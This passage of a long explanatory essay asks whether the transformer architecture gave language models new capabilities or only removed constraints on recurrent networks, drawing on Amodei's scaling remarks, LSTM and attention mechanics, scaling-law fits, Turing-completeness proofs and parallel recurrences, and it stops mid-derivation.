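# Do architectures such as the transformer add new power to AI models, or only remove constraints?

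## The claim, and how recurrent networks and transformers work

The transformer is the neural-network architecture behind most large language models. An architecture is the fixed layout of a network's operations, as distinct from the numbers the network learns, its training data and its training procedure. A team at Google published the transformer in 2017. Until then, the standard choice for language was the recurrent neural network (RNN), especially a gated variety called long short-term memory (LSTM). An RNN reads a text one item at a time and carries a summary forward. Language models improved enormously in the years after the change. A natural explanation is that the transformer gave them some new power. A more deflationary one is that the older networks had a fault that kept them from benefiting fully from data and computing power, and the transformer removed it.

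In the 2023 podcast interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, the host, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested that algorithmic advances do not increase the power of compute but get rid of "the artificial hindrances that older architectures have". Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave qualified agreement: "That's a little how I think about it." Three minutes earlier, Patel had raised the opposing view. He had said that scaling up LSTMs would not have led to Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, and had asked whether people who emphasized scale were giving the transformer too little credit.

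The constraint view is that a new architecture removes an obstacle to what data and compute could already produce. The added-power view is that a new architecture lets models do what the older one could not do with any realistic resources.

### Weights, loss and compute

A neural network performs a long series of simple arithmetic operations. Software first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, which is a list of numbers. The first layer of the network multiplies the vector by a table of numbers, sums the products, and applies a simple nonlinear function, commonly one that sets negative results to zero. It passes the results to the next layer, which repeats the process with its own table. The entries in these tables are called weights, or parameters. The architecture determines how many tables there are and which numbers are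 multiplied together, and the values of the weights then determine what the network outputs for a given input.

Training is the search for good weights, which start out random. The network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then computes the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that did come next, averaged over many positions. A probability of 25% gives a loss of about 1.39 at that position, 50% gives 0.69, and 100% gives zero. The program uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the loss, shifts all the weights a little that way, and moves on to more text.

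A network must be able to do a great deal to predict the next words well, as Amodei's examples show. It needs some arithmetic to continue a text that breaks off after "two plus two equals". To continue a story in which Mary leaves an object in a room and Chuck takes it away unseen, it needs some account of what Mary believes.

Compute here means the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern reports that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 175 billion weights and took 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train, or about 3 × 10²³ operations. As compute grows, loss falls smoothly. On logarithmic axes the curve is close to a straight line over a wide range, and its slope shows how much loss falls with each tenfold increase in compute. Amodei told Patel that this average loss is sometimes predictable to several significant figures, but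 that it is very hard to predict when a particular skill, such as adding numbers or writing code, will appear.

### The Big Blob of Compute

Amodei first noticed the regularity in recurrent networks while working on speech recognition at the Chinese company Baidu. He says he simply tried adding layers to the RNN, training it for longer and giving it more data, and saw consistent patterns. Shortly before OpenAI was founded, he met Ilya Sutskever, one of its co-founders, who told him, "The models, they just want to learn." "Want" is a figure of speech for the observation that training keeps lowering the loss wherever the set-up allows it. Amodei took the remark as practical advice to remove obstacles, supply good data, give the models enough room, and avoid numerically bad conditions.

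The origin of this idea supports the constraint view. RNNs already improved with scale, so the transformer cannot have introduced that property. But speech recognition depends less on distant context than a novel or a computer program does, so an RNN's weakness would show less there. Sutskever has since shifted his emphasis. An article in the newsletter Transformer, *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, quotes him as calling 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and adding that it is now "back to the age of research again".

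Amodei set out his view in an internal OpenAI document, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". According to the journalist Kevin Roose, who quotes from it in *The Essay That Started the AI Race*, the document dates to 2017 and never appeared outside the company. Amodei wrote that intelligent behavior comes mostly from "a large, minimally structured mass of computational capacity", which a rich environment and a suitable training process then shape. He compared the work to making snowflakes, which nobody can assemble from bits of ice with tweezers, so one has to set up a chamber with the right conditions and wait for them to form.

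He has since listed the conditions twice from memory, first in Patel's 2023 interview and again in 2026. The second time, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel had asked him what the scaling hypothesis now was.

| Factor | Snowflake passage, in Roose | 2023 interview | 2026 interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | raw material | yes | yes |
| Number of parameters | size of the chamber | yes | no |
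| Quantity of data | the wait ("quantity of experience") | yes | yes |
| Quality of data | no | yes | yes, with breadth |
| Length of training | the wait | no | yes |
| Training target | laws of physics | yes | yes |
| Numerical conditioning | temperature, pressure, humidity ("normalization, shape") | yes | yes, as two items |
| Symmetries of the architecture | no | yes | no |

The last row bears on the transformer. A symmetry here is a change in the input that should make no difference to how the network processes it. For example, a cat is still a cat if it moves to another corner of a photograph. A convolutional network, a common design for images, respects this symmetry by applying the same small filter at every place. An LSTM does something similar for time by using the same weights at every step. Amodei said in 2023 that an architecture that ignores the right symmetries "doesn't work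 or it's very inefficient". Much of the dispute between the two views is over which of these is true, because more compute will make up for inefficiency but not for a network that doesn't work.

He put his complaint about LSTMs in the same category. He told Patel that they "artificially close things off" because they cannot attend over the whole context. When they cannot reach text from far enough back, "the compute doesn't flow". He counted transformers among the changes that let it flow.

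In 2026, Amodei left symmetries off the list. He said that he still held the hypothesis and had seen little that was inconsistent with it, and he said more bluntly than in 2023 that cleverness and new techniques do not matter very much. The omission may not mean much, since in 2023 he forgot the seventh item and named five items as his "key four". He is also unsure of the date, which he placed around the publication of the transformer paper in one interview and just after the release of GPT-1, OpenAI's first transformer language model, in the other. Still, without symmetries, architecture fits only under numerical conditioning, and an LSTM's trouble with the distant past is at most partly a numerical problem. The 2026 list therefore states the scaling hypothesis more cleanly but has no obvious place for the transformer. Amodei remains confident. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei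 declares "there is no end to the rainbow"*, he told the Financial Times that the big blob of compute has a long way to go.

The 2023 interview itself poses a harder problem for anyone who cites Amodei in support of the constraint view. Patel asked what would explain a plateau in scaling, if one came. Amodei said one possible cause was the wrong architecture, and that with an older network such as an LSTM or an RNN "the slope would be different". He added that "it still might be that we get there", but that some things are very hard to represent without the ability to attend far into the past.

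These remarks make different claims. "We might still get there" is the view that architectures only remove constraints. A different slope is a stronger claim. If an LSTM merely wasted four-fifths of its compute, its line on the graph would lie above the transformer's and run parallel to it, and five times as much compute would close the gap at any scale. With a shallower slope, the necessary multiple keeps growing until nobody can supply enough compute. (The section on training compute gives measurements of these slopes.) "Very hard to represent" is stronger still, since it concerns what the network can hold at all, however much compute it gets. Amodei was speaking off the cuff and probably did not mean to separate these claims. Separating them requires looking at what the two architectures do with the same text.

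### One sentence through an LSTM

Suppose the next word after "The dogs by the river" is "bark". To assign "bark" a higher probability than "barks", a network must use the fact that the subject, "dogs", is plural. The subject is four words before the verb, with a singular noun, "river", in between.

An LSTM processes the words strictly in order. What it carries from one step to the next is its hidden state, a summary of fixed size. In an LSTM this summary has two parts, a memory c and an output h, each a list of perhaps several hundred or a few thousand numbers. At step t the network combines the current word's vector with the previous output and computes from them a set of candidate values g, which it might write into memory, and three gates. A gate is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each slot of the memory. The forget gate f sets how much of each slot survives (the name is unfortunate,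 since a value of 1 means full retention). The input gate i sets how much of each candidate value goes in. The output gate o sets how much of the memory shows in the output. With multiplication slot by slot, the update is:

cₜ = fₜ × cₜ₋₁ + iₜ × gₜ

hₜ = oₜ × tanh(cₜ)

The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1.

Suppose, for simplicity, that training has made one slot track grammatical number, with +1 for plural. In a real network this information is usually spread across many slots, and nobody chooses which ones. At "The", the slot barely changes. At "dogs", its input gate opens and +1 goes in. At "by", "the" and "river", the input gate stays near 0 and the forget gate is at, say, 0.95, so after these three steps the slot holds 0.95³, or about 0.86. If the input gate opened at "river", the singular noun would overwrite the plural one. The output gate then lets the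 value through, and a final table of weights turns the output into probabilities, with "bark" more likely than "barks".

The example shows where Amodei's complaint applies, but also that "closed off" is a bit strong. With a forget gate at 0.95, 0.6% of the original value would remain after a hundred further words, but with a gate at 0.999, 90% would remain. An LSTM can therefore hold on to a fact for a long time if training finds the right gate values, but it cannot go back to earlier words. It has to store information from each word as it reads it, before the later text has shown which details will matter, and its memory is the same size after ten thousand words as after ten.

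A recurrent network must also compute its updates in order, because each update needs the output of the previous one. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, named this sequential computation as the fundamental constraint of recurrent models. The stated motive for the transformer was therefore to remove a constraint, though not the one Amodei stressed.

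### The same sentence through a transformer layer

A transformer layer takes the vectors of all five words together. It multiplies each of them by three tables of learned weights and so gives every position three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. Loosely speaking, the query at "river" encodes what kind of information would help with predicting the next word, the key at "dogs" encodes what kind of information is available there, and the value at "dogs" is the information itself. Attention is the operation that brings them together. In the notation of Vaswani and colleagues, with all queries stacked into a matrix Q, all keys into K and all values into V, it is:

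Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

The product QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of positions. Each score is the dot product of a query and a key, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. A high score means a good match. Suppose the keys and queries have four entries each, so dₖ is 4, and the query at "river" scores 6 against the key of "dogs", 2 against its own key and 0 against the other three. Dividing by √4 gives 3, 1 and three zeros. Softmax then raises e to each of these powers and divides by the total, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. Here "dogs" gets about 78%, "river" about 11%, and the other three words about 4% each.

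The output at "river" is the sum of the five value vectors, weighted in these proportions. Suppose one entry of the value vector stands for grammatical number, with +1 at "dogs", −1 at "river" and 0 elsewhere. That entry of the output is then 0.78 − 0.11, or 0.67, which is positive and so indicates a plural. The information went from "dogs" to "river" in one operation, so it did not have to be preserved through three updates.

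The division by √dₖ is the kind of numerical precaution that Amodei classes as conditioning. If the entries of queries and keys are independent with a variance of 1, their dot product has a variance of dₖ. With long vectors, the scores would therefore grow large, softmax would put almost all the attention on one position, and the gradient, which training uses to adjust the weights, would nearly vanish. Dividing by √dₖ counteracts this by making the scores smaller.

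During training, the network must not have access to the word it has to predict, so a mask sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero. At "dogs", for example, only "The" and "dogs" itself can receive any weight. The formula also doesn't account for word order, so the original model added a vector for its position to each word at the bottom of the network. Because a weighted average mixes information from different words, each layer ran eight sets of queries, keys and values side by side, each with 64 numbers per position, and joined the results back into a vector of 512. One such set, or head, might pick out the subject of a sentence while another picks out the preceding word. After attention, a small network called the feed-forward layer processes each position separately. It expands the 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones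 to zero and reduces the result back to 512.

The 2017 model was built for translation and had two stacks of six layers, one for the source sentence and one for its translation. GPT-style language models keep a single stack with the mask. A final table of weights turns the last vector into probabilities for the next token, as in an LSTM.

Translation systems already used attention before 2017, nearly always as an addition to a recurrent network, as Vaswani and colleagues point out. They kept the attention and removed the recurrence, so the transformer literally came about by taking something away. This is suggestive, but it doesn't settle whether the resulting models can do more. Removing the recurrence also has a drawback. An LSTM's memory has a fixed size, whereas a transformer has to store the keys and values of the whole text and compare each new position with all the earlier ones, so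 the work of attention grows with the square of the text's length.

### The Bitter Lesson and unhobbling

Two better-known ideas resemble the constraint view. One is in *The Bitter Lesson*, by the reinforcement-learning researcher Rich Sutton (2019). Amodei told Patel in 2026 that his own hypothesis was "basically the same" as Sutton's. Sutton's claim is about research strategy. He found that over seventy years of AI, researchers kept building their own knowledge of a domain into their programs, which helped at first and then stalled, and that general methods with more computation overtook them. In chess, deep search beat the programs that drew on human understanding of the game, and Go followed the same pattern twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical models beat hand-made knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract. The two methods Sutton expects to keep scaling are search and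 learning.

In all of Sutton's cases, the losing approach is human expertise written into program code. Neither an LSTM nor a transformer contains rules of grammar. Both are general learning methods, so one can accept everything in the essay and still hold either view of what separates them. The essay also conflicts less with Amodei's 2023 list than it seems to. Sutton includes "symmetries" among the things researchers should stop building in, but he was warning against simple human ways of thinking about the world. In the same essay he describes successful vision networks as using convolution and certain invariances, which is the sort of structure Amodei had in mind. Sutton's doubts about large language models, which Patel reports after interviewing him, are more awkward for Amodei. In Patel's paraphrase, which he marks as his own, a system with the true core of human learning would not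 need such quantities of data and specially built practice environments. Amodei granted that the data poses a real puzzle and guessed that it would not matter.

Gwern went further than Amodei in playing down architecture. In his 2020 essay, he described intelligence as simple units and learning algorithms plus diverse experience at great scale, and GPT-3 impressed him all the more because he considered its architecture, from early 2018, "magnificently obsolete". That architecture was still a transformer, so GPT-3's success is good evidence that a model can do without the transformer's later refinements, but not about how an LSTM of the same size would have performed. Gwern's remark that plain fully connected networks work surprisingly well on many tasks is more relevant, though he offers it as a possibility about attention at scale and does not test it on a language model of GPT-3's size.

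Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, coined the term "unhobbling." He opens *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), with Sutskever's remark about models that want to learn. The word suggests the same image Patel offered Amodei, a runner with his legs tied, but Aschenbrenner applies it to a later stage. His hobbled model has finished its basic training on text and has abilities in its weights that users cannot get at. The remedies are further training on human feedback, letting the model write out intermediate steps before it answers, giving it tools such as a web browser, or embedding it in a larger program that plans and checks. He credits written-out steps with the equivalent of more than ten times the compute on mathematical problems. The LSTM's obstacle acts earlier, during training, and can keep the network from acquiring an ability at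 all, which leaves nothing to unlock later. Context length, which Aschenbrenner also counts as unhobbling, falls between the two cases because how much text a model can take in depends partly on its architecture.

Aschenbrenner puts the transformer under a different heading, algorithmic efficiencies, with everything else that acts as a multiplier on compute. In a footnote he estimates the gain from a transformer-like breakthrough at "very roughly" tenfold. Taken at face value, this is a quantified version of the constraint view, in which the old architecture does as well as the new one if given ten times the compute. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's remark about slopes, because if the slopes differ, no single multiplier is right at every scale.

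## What would count as new power

One architecture can be more powerful than another in four ways. It can have more expressive power, meaning some setting of its weights computes a function that no setting of the other's weights can, under stated limits on size, precision and number of steps. Training can find better weights for it, even if both architectures can compute the same functions. It can reach a given loss with less compute. Or it can approach a lower loss as compute grows without limit. An architecture may be better in one of these ways and equal or worse in the others. A proof can establish what an architecture is able to compute, but only experiments show what training finds and how much compute it needs. Nobody can run an experiment with unlimited compute, so claims about the loss in that limit always rest on extrapolation.

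### The loss curve and its three parameters

The cost of a given loss and the loss in the limit both appear in one formula, which researchers fit to the results of many training runs:

L(C) = E + a·C^(−α)

L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the irreducible loss, which the curve approaches as C grows. The coefficient a is how far the loss exceeds E when C is 1, and the scaling exponent α sets how fast this excess shrinks as C grows. If α is 0.1, a thousandfold increase in compute roughly halves the excess, because 1000^(−0.1) is about 0.5. E is above zero because even a perfect reader could not fully predict text. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, fitted this curve to LSTMs and transformers trained on web text. They put E at 1.9 and list other groups' estimates on similar text, which range from 1.68 to 2.01.

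One way to compare two curves is to estimate how much more compute the worse method needs to match the better one. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, called this number the compute-equivalent gain. They defined it for improvements to a finished model, such as teaching it to use a web browser, but it also applies to architectures. If a model with the improvement is trained with compute C, and a model without it would need an estimated compute C′ to perform equally well, the gain is C′/C. Both methods must make the best use of their compute, or the ratio partly measures bad tuning. Davidson and colleagues also caution that a gain of 5 on one benchmark doesn't make an improvement as useful overall as five times the compute, since extra compute tends to help with everything.

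As an invented example, suppose the old architecture has E = 1.5, a = 2 and α = 0.1, and C is measured in multiples of some small training run. The small run gives a loss of 3.5, a run a thousand times larger gives about 2.5, and one a million times larger gives about 2.0. Now suppose a new architecture differs in only one of E, a and α.

If only a changes, from 2 to 1.6, the old design with compute C′ matches the new one with compute C when 2·C′^(−0.1) = 1.6·C^(−0.1). Solving for C′/C gives (2/1.6)^10, so the old design needs about 9.3 times as much compute, whatever C is. This is a fixed saving, like Aschenbrenner's rough tenfold for a transformer-like breakthrough. The difference in loss still shrinks, from 0.4 at the small run to 0.1 at a million times its compute, so a narrowing gap in loss doesn't mean that the old design needs a smaller multiple of the new design's compute.

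If only α changes, from 0.1 to 0.12, the two designs perform equally well at the small run. In larger runs, the old design needs C^1.2 compute to match the new design at C, so the new design's advantage is a factor of C^0.2, which grows with C. Amodei's remark that an LSTM's slope "would be different" is a claim of this kind.

If E alone falls from 1.5 to 1.4, the new design reaches a loss of 1.5 when C is about 10¹³, while the old design never reaches that loss.

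| Compute of the new design | Gain if a falls to 1.6 | Gain if α rises to 0.12 | Gain if E falls to 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.3 | 1 | 1.7 |
| 10³ | 9.3 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| 10⁶ | 9.3 | 16 | 9.2 |
| 10⁹ | 9.3 | 63 | 158 |
| 10¹² | 9.3 | 251 | 6.7 million |

A scale-dependent improvement is a change whose gain depends on the amount of compute, like those in the last two columns. Gundlach and colleagues treat this gain as a function of compute rather than a single number, and they note that the function can be undefined where one method levels off.

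The last two columns look rather alike for the first six powers of ten. An experiment over that range could show that the saving grows, but it would be hard to tell whether α or E was responsible. Gundlach and colleagues deal with this by treating E as a property of the data, the same for every model, so any difference between architectures must appear in a or α. Their results give this some support, since E came out close to 1.9 for each of their model families when they let it vary between 1.3 and 2.2.

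It is still an assumption. A predictor that receives only the last ten words must level off at a higher loss than one that receives the whole text, if the missing words contain anything useful. Each LSTM is also limited, by the fixed size of its hidden state, but this needn't limit the whole curve, because the curve describes a series of ever larger models, and a larger LSTM has a larger hidden state.

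A change in *a* fits the constraint view very well, and a change in *E* is the clearest case for the added-power view. A change in *α* is harder to classify. Because the added-power view is about realistic resources, a difference in *α* could favor the constraint view for small models, where using the extra compute is practical, and the added-power view for large ones.

### Why unlimited resources settle nothing

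Architectures need to be compared within a budget, because without one nearly all of them could compute anything in principle. George Cybenko showed in 1989 that a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range as closely as one likes, provided the layer is wide enough. Such universal approximation theorems don't guarantee that the necessary width is practical, or that training would find the weights.

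For networks that process sequences, the usual standard of power is the Turing machine, the mathematical model of a general computer. It has a finite table of rules and reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time. A class of networks is Turing complete if it can compute whatever Turing machines can. *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1992) proved that recurrent networks with a fixed number of units are Turing complete, and that 1,058 units are enough for a universal machine, which can run any program.

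Siegelmann and Sontag store the tape in the digits of numbers. They split it at the machine's current position and treat each half as a stack, a pile of bits from which one can take only the top one. They write each stack as a base-4 fraction q, using the digit 1 for a stored 0 and the digit 3 for a stored 1. A 1 on top of a 0 is therefore 3/4 + 1/16, or 13/16. To read the top bit, the network computes 4q − 2 and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. Here that gives 1.25, which is clipped to 1, the top bit. To remove this bit, the network computes 4q − 3 and gets 1/4, which is a stack holding a single 0. To add a 0, it computes q/4 + 1/4. An ordinary recurrent network can do all of this because the steps use only multiplication by constants, addition and clipping.

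*On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (Pérez, Marinković and Barceló, 2019) gives a separate proof that transformers can simulate any Turing machine. The transformer in the proof produces one output vector for each step of the Turing machine, recording the machine's state and the symbol under its head. It has no tape, so it retrieves a cell's contents by attending to the last step at which the machine visited that cell and copying the symbol written there. Four layers are enough. The proof needs exact position information and "hard" attention, which puts all the weight on the best match instead of spreading it as softmax does. Without any position information, the same kind of network can't determine whether a string contains an even number of a's.

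According to the survey of earlier proofs in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), Bhattamishra and colleagues showed in 2020 that a transformer can simulate a recurrent network, and relied on the 1992 theorem for the rest of their proof.

So both families are fully general if arithmetic is exact and time is unlimited, which favors neither view. The proofs show that suitable weights exist, using weights chosen by hand. Pérez and colleagues note that Turing completeness doesn't ensure that a network can learn algorithms in practice.

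### What changes at finite precision

Real hardware rounds its numbers, which quickly breaks the 1992 construction. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, estimate that a 32-bit number can store roughly 15 zeros. They studied recurrent networks with ordinary precision and one update per input symbol, and found that designs practitioners considered nearly interchangeable differ in what they can do.

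Their main comparison is between the LSTM and the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative with fewer gates. The task is to recognize strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. An LSTM can do this by counting. With the forget gate and the input gate both at 1, its update becomes cₜ = cₜ₋₁ + gₜ, and if g is +1 for each a and −1 for each b, cₜ ends at zero exactly when the numbers match. A GRU can't do the same, because its new state is a weighted average of the old state and a candidate between −1 and 1. That average always stays between −1 and 1, so the state can't hold a growing count.

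Trained networks behaved accordingly. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM and a GRU with ten units each on strings with up to 100 a's. The LSTM generalized well up to 256 a's. The GRU accepted strings with one b too many once there were more than 38 a's, well within its training range. On a test set of 1,000 strings, the LSTM scored 100% and the GRU 87%. The LSTM's gates never quite reached 1, so small errors in its count built up on longer strings.

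Weiss and colleagues' term "unbounded" counting is a slight idealization. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves that simple recurrent networks with finite precision are exactly as powerful as finite automata, machines with a fixed number of states and no other memory. The basic reason also applies to an LSTM: a fixed quantity of finite-precision numbers can take only finitely many values. In practice, the size of the limit matters more than the theorem. A counter in a standard 32-bit number can go up by ones to about 16.8 million before rounding stops it, whereas the stack runs out after about 15 entries.

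Precision matters for transformers too. Pérez and colleagues point out that their own result fails at fixed precision, which allows only finitely many distinct position codes. However, Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, show that a transformer with a fixed number of weights at fixed precision can simulate any Turing machine if it can write unlimited intermediate steps and its context window, the stretch of recent text it can attend to, is long enough. The window has to grow only with the memory the machine uses, not with its running time. The simulation is slower than the machine itself, needing on the order of t × s written steps for a machine that takes t steps and uses s cells of tape.

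*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) concludes the opposite, that a single fixed transformer with finite precision isn't Turing complete. The disagreement seems to come from what counts as a single transformer, since Li and Wang use a formula to change the position codes as the window gets longer. When the number of steps is also limited, transformers face restrictions of their own, which the section on step-by-step computation covers.

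### One change, two baselines

A skeptic could say that the dispute is only about wording, because any improvement can be described as the removal of whatever prevented it. For example, "the transformer can go back to earlier words" and "the LSTM cannot go back to earlier words" describe the same fact. We call it an added ability of the transformer if our baseline is the LSTM, and a defect in the LSTM if our baseline is an ideal learner.

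The choice of baseline can even change a measured rate of progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only some of their weights for each token. The compute-equivalent gain of these same models grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays constant at 2 when measured against ordinary transformers.

But the two views predict different results if someone removes the obstacle another way. Suppose the claim is that recurrent networks fell behind because their updates have to run in order. One can test this by building a recurrent network that trains in parallel without attention. If it catches up, that supports the constraint view, because removing the obstacle was enough. If it stays behind, either the transformer contributed something else or the diagnosis was wrong.

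The different route must not rely on the new architecture's own mechanisms. If an LSTM catches up after someone adds attention, that is evidence for attention. An old design's failure to catch up is also weaker evidence than its success, since it may have had too little tuning. Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on scaling LSTMs and concede that a more extensive search might narrow the gap they measured, or even change the exponent.

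An early study of gates in recurrent networks comes close to being such a test. Plain recurrent networks, which have no gates, usually did worse than LSTMs and GRUs, which have them. In *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo (2016) tested whether plain networks could store less or were only harder to train. They ran hundreds to thousands of training runs for each architecture and task to find the best settings. In one experiment, the networks had to memorize random labels for random inputs. All the designs stored about five bits per weight, and the plain network stored slightly more than the LSTM. On harder tasks, the plain network remained far more difficult to train. The gates had therefore made training easier without adding storage, which fits the constraint view, although few people had enough compute to do without them.

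Collins and colleagues also found no sign that the designs differed in the operations they could carry out. Two years later, Weiss and colleagues did find such a difference in counting experiments with the LSTM and the GRU, which had stored nearly the same amount per weight in the earlier study. Better training settings wouldn't remove this difference, because the GRU's update rule keeps its state between −1 and 1 whatever its weights are.

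## Training on all positions at once

Vaswani and colleagues argued that sequential computation limited recurrent models. Researchers have since found a way to remove this obstacle without using attention, so it is the easiest one to test.

The problem is specific to training. When a model generates text, it has to produce the tokens in order, whatever its architecture, because each token depends on the ones before it. During training, the whole text already exists. If it is 2,048 tokens long, every correct next token is known in advance, so the network can make all the predictions at once if its architecture allows it.

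A transformer can process all positions in a training text at once. In its first layer, the query, key and value at token 1,500 depend only on that token and its position, so a chip can compute them for every position in one large matrix multiplication. A mask prevents each prediction from using later words. The second layer needs the first layer's output, but it also handles all positions together. The number of sequential steps therefore depends on the number of layers and stays the same however long the text is.

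An LSTM has to finish token 1,499 before it can update its memory at token 1,500. A program can multiply all the word vectors by their weights ahead of time, but it has to do the rest of the work one token at a time. Training on a text of 2,048 tokens therefore takes 2,048 successive steps forward, and as many back to work out how to adjust the weights. Adding more chips doesn't reduce the number of steps. Programmers can run many texts side by side, but as Vaswani and colleagues point out, memory limits how many fit when the texts are long.

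"Attention Is All You Need" also compares the amount of arithmetic in a single layer. For n tokens and vectors of d numbers, attention takes on the order of n²·d operations and a recurrent layer n·d². Ignoring constants, with d at 512, a sentence of 50 tokens takes 1.3 million operations for attention and 13 million for recurrence. At 2,048 tokens, attention takes four times as many operations as recurrence. Its advantage on long texts is therefore that the operations don't have to happen in order, even though there are more of them.

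### The translation results of 2017

The first evidence came from translation, where the usual score, BLEU, measures from 0 to 100 how closely a machine's output overlaps with human translations. GNMT was Google's recurrent system, and ConvS2S used convolutions instead of recurrence. An ensemble combines the predictions of several models.

| Model | English–German BLEU | Training cost | English–French BLEU | Training cost |
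|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 39.92 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| GNMT ensemble | 26.30 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 41.16 | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| ConvS2S | 25.16 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 40.46 | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

On English to German, the base transformer beat the single GNMT model by 2.7 BLEU points with a seventh of the training compute. On English to French, which had eight times as much training data, it scored 1.8 points lower than GNMT with about a fortieth of the compute. The big transformer's English to French score is slightly uncertain because the paper's table and abstract give 41.8 but the main text gives 41.0, which would put the model just below the GNMT ensemble.

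Vaswani and colleagues estimated the number of arithmetic operations used to train each model by multiplying the training time by the number of chips and by an estimate of each chip's sustained speed. The base model, for example, trained for 12 hours on eight chips rated at 9.5 trillion operations a second. This method counts an idle chip the same as a busy one, so the figures for GNMT include any time its chips spent waiting.

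Sequential training slows the rate at which a lab can use compute, but it doesn't change how much a model learns from each operation. Comparisons between architectures therefore depend on how compute is measured. A loss curve plotted against the actual number of operations excludes this slowdown, while a table based on chip time includes it.

The table also suggests that attention contributed something besides parallel training. ConvS2S can process all positions at once too, but the base transformer beat it on English to German by 2.1 points with about a third of the training compute. The comparison is loose because different teams built and tuned the two systems.

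### Chips that favor parallel work

Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that most labs train on, are extremely fast at matrix multiplication. Nvidia's H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, according to Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues (2024), in *FlashAttention-3*, but it can read only 3.35 trillion bytes a second from its main memory. To run at full speed, it has to perform about 295 operations for every byte it loads.

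An LSTM processing one text uses each 16-bit weight for one multiplication and one addition per step, or one operation per byte. If the chip has to reload the weights at every step, it is idle more than 99% of the time. A transformer layer loads each weight once and uses it for all 2,048 tokens. An LSTM could keep the chip as busy by processing about 300 texts in parallel, if they fit in memory.

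The transformer's designers took the hardware into account when choosing how to score a query against a key. The two common methods were a dot product and a small neural network. Vaswani and colleagues describe them as similar in theoretical complexity, but they chose the dot product because existing matrix multiplication code made it much faster in practice.

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that this sort of fit often decides which ideas succeed. An idea wins the hardware lottery if it prevails because it suits the available chips and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Her main example is deep learning. Most of the algorithms existed by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were badly suited to multiplying matrices, so the field had to wait until researchers repurposed GPUs, which were made for video games. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 processor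 cores to train a network that could recognize cats. A year later, another team did the same with two processor cores and four GPUs.

The same kinds of models also tend to keep winning the lottery. Hooker estimates that developing a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years, so manufacturers design for models that already have paying customers. Unusual models then fall further behind. For example, capsule networks, an alternative to the standard vision network, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs.

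Hooker doesn't discuss LSTMs or transformers, and she concedes that it is hard to know how an idea would have fared on different hardware. Her argument fits this case, but only to a degree. LSTMs, like transformers, consist mainly of matrix multiplications, and they were the standard for language on GPUs until 2017, though they were slow to train at scale. If hardware fully explained the transformer's success, that success would be little evidence of what it can compute, and an LSTM that could use a GPU equally well should catch up.

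### Recurrences that can run in parallel

Some recurrences don't need to run in order. Suppose the update has the form

hₗ = aₗ × hₗ₋₁ + bₗ

where aₗ and bₗ depend only on the current word. This is a linear recurrence. Two successive updates of this kind combine into one of the same kind. For example, "halve it and add 3" followed by "double it and add 1" is the same as "add 7". A chip can therefore combine steps 1 and 2, steps 3 and 4, and so on, all at the same moment, then combine the resulting pairs, and so on. With some bookkeeping to recover the states in between, 2,048 steps take about 11 rounds. This procedure is called a parallel scan. State-space models, modern recurrent designs such as Mamba, have linear updates for this reason.

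The trick doesn't work for an unmodified LSTM, because the previous output passes through gates and tanh, and two such steps don't simplify into one step of the same form. Making the update linear lets the trick work but changes the network, and linear recurrences can't do everything that nonlinear ones can (the section on step-by-step computation covers this). A fairer test of the constraint view would keep the nonlinear update and still train it in parallel.

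Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *ParaRNN*, did this at Apple. Their method is to stop treating the hidden states as a chain of results and treat them as the unknowns in a system of equations. If f is the network's update and xₗ is the word at position l, the system is

h₁ = f(0, x₁), h₂ = f(h₁, x₂), …, h_L = f(h_L₋₁, x_L)

One can solve such a system by Newton's method, which starts from a guess and improves it repeatedly. The first guess for each state is f(0, xₗ), as if every word were the first in the text, and a chip can compute all of these at once. Each round then has two parts. The first finds how far each equation is from holding:

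rₗ = f(hₗ₋₁, xₗ) − hₗ

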